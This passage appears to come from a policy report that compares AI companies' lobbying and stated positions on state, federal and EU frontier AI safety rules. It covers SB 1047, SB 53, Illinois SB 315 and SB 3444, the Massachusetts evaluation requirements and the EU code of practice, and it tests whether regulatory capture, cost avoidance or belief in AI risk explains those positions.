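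The institute also records that TechNet, a trade association representing Google, opposed SB 53. TechNet's position on the committee's list is "oppose unless amended", and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took the same position. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA. In its entries on Meta, the institute cites CCIA's opposition to the RAISE Act and SB 315, but it gives Meta no stance on SB 53. To treat the three bills alike, the table lists Meta as opposing SB 53 through an association.

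The institute describes Anthropic as departing from its earlier approach in 2025, when the company wrote that the federal government was the best place to address frontier safety. Anthropic had written much the same to Newsom in August 2024, saying that these risks "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but that it didn't expect Congress to act in time.

Three of these errors make a company look more hostile to regulation, or less consistent about it, than it was, while the error about Meta does the opposite. None of them makes a supporter look like an opponent.

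The legislature's own lists also have gaps. The committee's June 2024 list of registered opponents of SB 1047 included many trade associations but no major AI developer, although Meta wrote to Wiener against the bill that same month. A Reuters story in ThePrint reported only that Google and Meta had "expressed concerns" about the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes the companies' letters and counts Google, Meta and Microsoft as opponents. The table also codes all three as opponents.

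### How SB 1047 divided the closed developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs". Both companies sold access to closed models, had already adopted safety policies like the ones the bill would have required, and thought federal rules were better in principle.

The companies differed over whether to wait for Congress. OpenAI listed three federal bills it had endorsed. By its description, one would give congressional backing to a government AI safety institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would train workers. None would have put a safety duty on OpenAI, so they were not a substitute for SB 1047.

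Anthropic's support for SB 1047 was cautious. It wrote "we are not certain of this" about its own verdict and never asked Newsom to sign the bill. It had earlier offered its support if legislators amended the bill, and they adopted many of its changes but not all. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had happened, and it worried that badly designed audits would distract from the main safety questions. If "support" meant asking the governor to sign, Elon Musk would be the only supporter of SB 1047 in the table.

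Parts of Anthropic's letter fit the capture hypothesis. Anthropic called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours". It also listed among the bill's main benefits that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks". Such liability weighs more on open-weight developers. But Anthropic would have taken on the same liability, and it also gave a reason unrelated to competitors. It expected serious misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks within perhaps one to three years.

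OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although they would have had the same advantage over open-weight rivals. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI.

Like Microsoft and Amazon, Google had an additional reason to object because it rents out large computing clusters. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the machines down. A cloud provider that developed its own models would therefore have paid to comply both as a developer and as an operator. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the customer checks "industry-killing". Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon and Google, also objected to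 them.

Meta's opposition is the easiest to predict from its business, because its main models in 2024 were open-weight. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

The open-source community objected in part to the shutdown requirement, and legislators amended the bill in June to make clear that the requirement applied only to copies a developer controlled. The June version left a harder problem, because the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone retrained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a new model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee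 its model's safety under those conditions, noting OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after extra training on roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A closed developer can monitor how customers retrain its model, but Meta had no such control over copies of Llama.

Google, Microsoft and Meta had different businesses and different policies on releasing weights, yet all three opposed the bill.

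Musk supported the bill in a post on X, which the institute treats as the position of his company xAI. xAI was training large models, so he was asking for rules on his own company as well as on others. His support also fits his many public warnings about AI. But xAI has no recorded stance on the three milder bills that followed, and in 2026 the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A post on X also takes much less effort than a detailed letter to a governor, so it is weaker evidence of commitment.

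Six companies in the table took a public position on SB 1047. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) mainly developed closed frontier models. Two of the six supported the bill, and both were closed developers. Two companies picked at random from the six would both be closed developers 40% of the time, so the positions on SB 1047 are almost no evidence that closed developers favour strict rules.

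### Why startups opposed a bill that exempted them

Small companies also fought SB 1047. Y Combinator, which invests in and advises startups, circulated a letter warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". The Markup reports that more than 130 startup founders signed it. Few of their companies could have come under the bill, which by the time it passed covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. Ghaffary (2024) notes that these thresholds would have exempted most smaller startups.

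Some of the opposition was based on a misreading of the bill, which required developers of very large models to submit test results to the state and made them guilty of perjury if they lied about a model's design or testing. The letter claimed that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which Wiener disputed.

The founders' better reason was that their products depended on models from companies the bill did cover. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. If the threat of liability had led Meta to stop releasing its weights, these startups would have had to pay a closed developer for access or find another open model. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that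 under SB 1047, overseas open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

Meta encouraged this worry by arguing that developers would release less if they feared responsibility for everything other people did with their models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes an open letter with a similar argument from the AI Alliance, a coalition of Meta, IBM and many startups. Meta had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the startups' dependence was real. That dependence was also a risk without SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Meta still launched a closed model in April 2026.

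The founders, like a chip maker, can lose from a rule on models even if it never applies to them. A revenue or spending threshold removes a startup's compliance costs but not this indirect loss. Startup opposition is therefore not proof that a bill would burden startups directly, and an exemption does not fully answer their complaint.

The letter may also exaggerate how united startups were. Y Combinator had a registered lobbyist working on the bill, so the number of signatures partly reflects Y Combinator's influence among founders. Two small AI companies, Elicit and Depict.ai, registered support for SB 1047 and later for SB 53.

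### What trade-association membership reveals

All of the later opposition that the table lists for Google, Meta and Amazon came through trade associations. Whether the companies themselves opposed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 depends on how well an association's position reflects its members' views.

A business group's position on an AI bill clearly doesn't always reflect its members' stake in AI. The registered opponents of SB 1047 included the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, whose members had little obvious stake in frontier AI. Business groups often support each other's campaigns, and a company that joins a large association for its work on tax or privacy may have no view on its other work.

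Associations can also make arguments that their members would find awkward. NetChoice, another technology trade group, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing in part that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical" and that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties (NetChoice, 2024). The same month, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) pointed out that "many of our members" had signed voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. A company that had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities would have trouble agreeing with NetChoice that the danger was entirely theoretical.

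Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315, is the clearest example of the limits of using an association's position as evidence of its partners' positions. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the group's partners. If partnership counted as a position, one Chamber of Progress letter against SB 315 would be treated as four independent observations from very different businesses, even though it reflected a single organisation's decision.

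But a company that disagrees with its association can say so publicly, and neither Google nor Meta is on record as doing this. Both had also opposed SB 1047 in their own names, so it is reasonable to think they disliked the later bills too, though perhaps less strongly. The evidence on Amazon is weaker because it has made no public statement on any of the four bills. Coding it as an opponent in 2024 and 2025 also assumes it was already a partner of Chamber of Progress then.

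Among the seven companies, SB 315 had two supporters and SB 53 had one. Neither bill had an opponent if only open statements count, but each had three if associations count as well. The later disagreement among AI companies is visible only when associations are included. But there was certainly a fight in Illinois, where, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the bill's backers faced a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

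In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce said it was worried about SB 1047's effect on startups. But in 2025 the chamber, CCIA and TechNet objected that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out smaller ones. They wrote that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models" and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047.

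A large company that wanted to use regulation against small competitors would ask for the bill to cover startups, but that request came from groups that opposed the bill. They may have been sincere, since a small company can build a dangerous model, or it may have been a tactic, since a bill that covered startups would have drawn more opposition. The company accused of wanting rules to crush startups endorsed an exemption for them, while its competitors' trade groups argued against it.

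### Which predictions fit

Company positions on SB 1047 fit the capture hypothesis poorly. Of the four bills, it would have burdened open-weight developers the most, so closed developers seeking an advantage should have liked it best. Instead, OpenAI and Google opposed it. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players." If that was right, Google opposed a bill that would have protected its own position.

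The hypothesis could still fit companies' positions on SB 1047, because the bill's liability, audits and delays might have cost a closed developer more than it could win from open-weight rivals. But cost doesn't explain their positions on SB 53, which was cheaper. In a letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had safety practices similar to its own. The law would therefore have cost all four companies little, but only Anthropic endorsed it.

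Anthropic did describe one competitive benefit of SB 53, writing that without it, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete. A company that intends to keep paying for safety work benefits if the law stops its rivals from saving money by cutting theirs. This is a form of raising rivals' costs, but it helps only a company that expects to do more safety work than its rivals would choose to do without the law.

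Cost avoidance better explains the companies' positions on SB 1047. Five of the seven opposed the bill, openly or through an association. They included closed developers, cloud partners and an open-weight developer, but the bill would have covered all of them. Cost avoidance does not explain the positions on SB 315, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted a yearly audit that neither California nor New York had imposed. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told the Illinois Senate Democrats that the company was the first AI lab to support the bill.

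OpenAI comes closest to fitting the prediction that companies accept weak rules to avoid strict ones. It opposed a demanding state bill in 2024 and supported a milder one in 2026, when two large states already had laws. It still preferred federal rules, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told state senators in April 2026 that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states, according to Capitol News Illinois. Such an approach would give OpenAI fairly uniform rules even if Congress did nothing. But a company that only wanted weak rules could have opposed the 2026 bill's audit requirement or stayed silent, as OpenAI had on SB 53. Opposing the bill would probably have achieved little, though, since it passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

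Microsoft and Amazon may have opposed SB 1047 because they sell products complementary to AI models, or because the bill would have regulated cloud providers directly and they wanted to avoid the costs. Nvidia would be a better test of the first explanation because it sells chips to model developers and would have had few duties under the bill, but it has no recorded position. The startups that signed Y Combinator's letter are the best evidence for the first explanation, since most had no compliance costs to avoid.

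Belief that AI is dangerous explains Anthropic's record and perhaps Musk's post, but it doesn't easily explain the positions of OpenAI and Google. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047. Their leaders could have believed in the danger and still thought the bill was a bad response to it, but a leader's public warning about extinction was a poor guide to whether the company would support a strict safety law.

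The table also shows a pattern that none of the five explanations predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that supported SB 315, earn their money chiefly from selling AI models. The three that opposed it through associations earn most of theirs from advertising or retail. Perhaps companies that sell mainly AI have more to gain from public trust in it. With five companies, though, such a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten, and it is easy to find a pattern like this after seeing the companies' positions. The pattern also does not hold for SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

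Anthropic is the only company that supported more than one of the four bills. It is a large closed developer that already had the required safety practices, and its leaders founded it to put safety first. Cost advantage, reputation and belief could each explain its three endorsements about equally well, and no other company in the table has a similar record for comparison.

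## What companies asked the rules to contain

A company can endorse a bill for many reasons, but the wording it asks for narrows them down. A company that wants to burden small rivals should want coverage thresholds low enough to include them, while one that fears a catastrophe should want strict duties on the largest developers, including itself.

A company's requests are imperfect evidence of its stance, because it can demand a strict rule that it expects legislators to reject and take credit for having asked. A request is stronger evidence when the rule has a real chance of passing.

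Most of the detailed requests on record come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because Google, Meta and Amazon largely left making them to trade associations. Anthropic and OpenAI both make most of their money from closed models, so the choice between open and closed weights can't explain differences in what they ask for.

### Coverage thresholds

In July 2025 Anthropic published a framework for transparency laws that exempted small developers. Its example cutoffs were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. SB 53 also used a $100 million figure at first, but legislators had raised it to $500 million by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes this change and several others to "opposition concerns". But three trade associations that opposed the bill complained that it left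 out smaller developers, which a higher threshold would not fix.

The $100 million revenue threshold fits the capture hypothesis slightly better than the enacted one, because it would have covered more mid-sized companies. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 had paired that amount of computing with a training cost of $100 million, which few startups could afford. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 within days of the final amendments, so it can't have cared much about the lower threshold.

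According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, Anthropic saw gaps in SB 53's computing threshold and wanted more detailed testing requirements. A computing threshold can miss a capable model that was cheap to train. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. Closing the gap would make the law follow danger more closely, as the belief hypothesis predicts, but it would also bring some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors under the law.

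The threshold may even exclude Anthropic, in which case the company endorsed a law that required almost nothing of it. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that found only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover just those two companies. That conclusion is probably too strong, because developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* also names Anthropic among the companies that the similar Illinois law covers.

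The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, proposed in 2026, changed the revenue test. It covers developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its terms match the version of the state's bill that Anthropic backed. Counting only AI revenue could have exempted an advertising company such as Meta, but the spending test would cover it. The spending test would also cover a lab that has nothing to sell yet but is too well funded to count as a small rival.

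OpenAI has been vaguer about who the rules should cover. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint promises rules "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems" and says they should not lock today's industry structure into law. Khan writes that the audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or who would pay for compliance, and both affect whether the plan protects new companies or shuts them out.

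### Enforcement before harm

SB 1047 would have let California act against a developer before its model had hurt anyone. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators sharply narrowed that power. It wanted courts to decide after a catastrophe instead whether the developer was liable, based partly on the quality of its safety plan. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. It reasoned that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state shouldn't prescribe them.

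Legislators dropped the agency from the bill and limited the state's power to sue before a catastrophe, though the attorney general could still seek court orders. Anthropic then called the bill "substantially improved" in a letter quoted in THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

These requests would have reduced the bill's cost to Anthropic, which is what a company avoiding costs would want. They would also have saved open-weight developers money. A critic could say the requests shifted the burden from prevention to liability, which weighs more on those developers, but the bill already contained that liability, and Anthropic was asking to remove other provisions.

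Anthropic's 2025 framework was also mild. CSIS counts it as one of the two lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and the only one without security measures such as protecting a model's weights from theft. CSIS finds the omission surprising because developers already have good reason to guard their weights. Up to 2025, Anthropic asked for more regulation than most of its competitors did but less than several legislators had proposed. A company desperate to stop a catastrophe might have asked for more, but it might also have settled for a light bill if it expected strict ones to fail.

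### The Massachusetts versions

The two companies' requests differed most clearly in Massachusetts in 2026. Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies and seek civil penalties. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a version weeks later that had none of these provisions.

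The contrast over testing holds up, but the one over lawsuits is doubtful. OpenAI was probably endorsing the text that a Senate committee released on 16 July, which allowed the attorney general to sue, according to a State House News Service report, Agency Checklists' *Poll* (2026). That text set up a commission to study outside audits instead of requiring them.

A week later, the Senate went further than either version with a floor amendment that added yearly audits and shortened the time between independent evaluations to 120 days (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026).

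| | Senate committee text, 16 July | House Amendment 166 | Senate text after the floor amendment, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of compliance | Commission to study it | Yearly, from July 2027 | Yearly, from January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation of the models' dangers | None | At least every 180 days | At least every 120 days |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can sue |
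| Positions | OpenAI probably endorsed it | Anthropic probably endorsed it | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan and made the disclosures the law requires, while the evaluator examines the models, including powerful ones that the company uses only internally, and forms a separate opinion of how dangerous they are. The company must give the evaluator its unredacted documents and most capable models. The evaluator then publishes a report, which must say whether it disagrees with the company's own account of the risks. Under the floor amendment, the evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research.

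*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted the state to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The company also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Google opposed the language as well.

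OpenAI's argument about delay is weaker than it sounds. The floor amendment schedules evaluations by the calendar, roughly three a year, and doesn't require companies to delay a release until one is done. Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Evaluations would take up staff time. A damning report might also persuade a company to hold a model back, but that is a reason to want the report.

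The fines matter much less than the evaluations, because Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its August 2026 pace. The evaluations require a company to give frequent access to outsiders who may publicly contradict it. Anthropic asked for this requirement when most of its large competitors would not.

The demand may be easier for Anthropic to meet than for them, though. Anthropic has announced that it gives a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. A legal duty would serve the same competitive interest that Anthropic described when it supported SB 53. It works against OpenAI and Google at least as much as against open-weight developers, and it doesn't work against startups.

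Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters that was published two days before the Senate was due to debate it. Agency Checklists reports that 75% supported requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for those that don't comply. Although a poll costs little for a company of Anthropic's size, sponsoring one suggests that the company wanted the bill to pass and wasn't only seeking credit for endorsing it.

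The bill's prospects were uncertain because the House had passed its own version without any frontier AI provisions, and the two chambers were still negotiating in early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline, after which the bill lapses.

### Liability and Illinois SB 3444

In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, confirms this with statements from both companies. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Fortune that the bill would provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting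 people and businesses have the technology.

Fernandez exaggerated. The protection covered only the largest harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

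Even so, the terms were generous to developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune that the law doesn't normally require proof of intent or recklessness when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Under SB 3444, a developer that carelessly caused a disaster could owe nothing. The bill also required a safety plan but provided no way to enforce it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on AI liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

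SB 3444 is the only bill in the dispute whose coverage threshold directly favoured big developers. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A company below that threshold would not have received the legal protection given to its largest competitors. The practical disadvantage may have been slight, because smaller models are less likely to cause a disaster on that scale.

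The capture hypothesis still doesn't explain OpenAI's support very well. The protection would have helped a large open-weight developer more than OpenAI, because such a developer is more exposed to liability. If OpenAI, a closed developer, had been trying to hurt these rivals, it should have wanted them to stay liable. Its support looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid costs.

Anthropic's opposition fits more than one explanation. By opposing the bill, Anthropic gave up protection for itself, as the belief hypothesis predicts, but it also left open-weight developers without that protection. The bill it preferred, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That would probably also have cost OpenAI, its main competitor, more than Anthropic, because OpenAI's main source of revenue is ChatGPT, a consumer product,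 while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that liability laws "should not provide blanket safe harbors". SB 3444 was not strictly a blanket protection, so OpenAI could claim to be consistent, but its emphasis had clearly changed. Khan calls the new position "a stance rather than a standard" because it leaves out how careful a developer must be and who could sue.

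### Preemption

A company's position on federal preemption depends heavily on what would replace the state laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without creating any national safety rules in their place.

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it too blunt and asking for a national transparency standard. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

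The four companies that reportedly wanted the moratorium included cloud partners, an advertising company with open-weight models, and developers of closed models. They all wanted to avoid state rules, and a moratorium without a national standard would have let them do so without accepting federal rules in return. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, even though it too would have saved the cost of complying with state rules.

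Anthropic doesn't object in principle to federal rules preempting state ones. When it endorsed SB 53, it repeated its preference for federal rules over "a patchwork of state regulations", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for a national standard, which the company's chief global affairs officer calls "reverse federalism". States would pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, and Congress would then adopt it. These laws would all require published safety plans with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, as the Illinois law already does.

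Lehane warned against states adding more requirements, particularly "highly technical reviews" by states. He didn't mention Massachusetts, but the version Anthropic had endorsed there required such reviews. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would divert startups' resources. That argument is weak against frontier safety laws because they exempt small companies from their main duties.

OpenAI had reason to hurry because state law had gone from self-reporting to outside audits in about ten months, a process that Terms.Law (2026) describes as a "ratchet". If each state copies the last and adds requirements, a company that can accept today's strictest law has an interest in setting the national standard at that level. We would expect this behavior from a company that supports a modest rule to prevent a stricter one.

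OpenAI's blueprint does ask for more than the states had enacted. Khan sets out its proposals in detail:

- Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release.
- CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model without penalty.

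Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress could override state laws at once, but there is still no agreed way to measure some of the dangers CAISI would test for, such as loss of control over a model. If preemption came first, working state laws would disappear before the federal system could replace them. She also points out that the deadline rule makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest, and that CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests.

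The order of events would therefore suit a company that wanted fewer rules. But OpenAI also proposed that CAISI take on new duties gradually, as it gained staff and expertise, and it would be strange for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation to request mandatory testing before release.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own plan. It proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan calls this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's, since it gives the evaluator the power that OpenAI withheld.

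The proposal is the strongest evidence in this record that Anthropic will ask for duties that could hurt it. Its income depends on releasing new models, so a regulator that could stop releases would threaten it far more than a $1 million fine. Two days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they were offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was. The episode shows that Anthropic's support for government power to stop a release doesn't extend to every use of that power, though export controls are not a testing system, and a company can want a regulator and still contest its decisions. After its models returned, Anthropic praised the Massachusetts evaluations.

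The plan also reversed Anthropic's position of 2024, when it had asked California to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. Either of two changes since then could explain the reversal. Anthropic's business had grown enormously, which made it better able to pay for compliance, and the evidence of danger had changed. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, which prompted even an administration opposed to AI regulation to consider reviewing models before release.

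Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it includes incident reporting, and it implies funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support, though he noted that no realistic draft would be perfect. This praise was faint enough that OpenAI could still oppose the final bill, so it is weak evidence of which duties the company would accept.

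### Testing and open-weight models

A rule that exempts every startup could still hurt a large open-weight competitor, most likely by requiring testing before release.

Suppose two large developers build equally capable models that could each help someone make a biological weapon. The closed developer filters dangerous requests, watches for suspicious customers and closes their accounts. The open-weight developer trains its model to refuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. A competent evaluator who takes safeguards into account will rate the open model as more dangerous, so only the closed developer passes, even though the same rule applies to both.

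A law requiring companies to let CAISI test their models before release would also put a new duty on large developers without a testing agreement, while those with one would continue what they already do. According to CSIS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have such agreements. None of the five depends mainly on open weights.

The reply is that Amendment 166 applies the same duty to open and closed models, with the same schedule, access and penalties. If an open model does worse in the test, that is because releasing weights removes safeguards, which a good test should take into account. Some duties also fall more heavily on closed developers. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents involving weights it has released, so the incident reporting in OpenAI's blueprint would in effect exempt open models.

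This reply shows that the rule has a purpose besides hurting competitors, but not that it burdens all developers equally. A closed developer could sincerely believe in the test and also expect to benefit if a rival does badly on it.

How much an open-weight developer would lose depends on what happens after a bad evaluation result. In Massachusetts the evaluator publishes a report and the developer can still release the model. OpenAI's blueprint would also leave the decision with the developer. Under Anthropic's plan the government could block the open model and allow the closed one. No one can recall downloaded weights, so the power to reverse a release would be of little use against an open model, and a cautious regulator would have to be stricter with it from the start. The capture argument is therefore strongest against Anthropic's plan, which is also the proposal that would put Anthropic's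 own releases most at risk.

A closed developer that wanted to attack open weights could have done so more directly by asking for a shutdown requirement like SB 1047's, which was one of the provisions that open-weight developers feared most. CSIS finds no such requirement in the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The House amendment and the Senate floor amendment in Massachusetts also left it out, although Anthropic was willing to support unusually strict terms there.

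A closed developer also has less to gain from the state bills than it first appears. Meta now keeps its best model closed, and a law like SB 53 would cover Mistral only if it trained a model above the computing threshold. The open-weight competitors that worry American companies most are Chinese, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from them. In Kennard's model of climate lobbying, it is harder for a company to profit from supporting a rule that doesn't reach some of its competitors. A national regulator that could keep Chinese models off the American market would reduce this problem, so a closed developer has more to gain from federal rules than from any of the state bills.

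## Who signed the EU code of practice and the 2026 open-weights letter

Legislators often amend a state bill while companies lobby over it, so two companies that disagree about it may have been judging different drafts. Two documents avoid this problem because each gave every developer the same text to consider. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A year later, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

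The table below shows whether each of the eleven companies signed the code and the letter. The entries on the code come from the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the letter's first signatories, and Microsoft's later copy of the same text, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the August list.

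| Company | EU code | Letter, 24 July 2026 | Letter, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | No | No |
| OpenAI | Signed | No | Yes |
| Google | Signed | No | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Signed | No | Yes |
| xAI/SpaceX | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Signed | No | Yes |
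| Hugging Face | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

### The fight over the AI Act

The code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI and Mistral had both tried to soften. The first draft of the Act mainly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators then considered rules for general-purpose models themselves. In June 2023 TIME reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that a system like GPT-3 was not "high-risk" in itself, even though people could put it to high-risk uses. That label would have brought much stricter duties. In May 2023 Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, but he took this back within days.

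Mistral was founded that spring and was soon lobbying too. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. In November 2023 Mensch argued publicly that the Act should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position the same month, proposing that model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

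They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, and Mistral, which gave its models away, both wanted the law to focus on how people used models. We would expect this from companies trying to avoid costs, whether or not they release their model weights.

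### What signing the code involves

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose a systemic risk.

According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the safety chapter must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the records for at least five years. They must also describe how they intend each model to behave, which topics it should refuse to discuss, and what standing instructions it receives.

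The AI Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these companies must show in some other way that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

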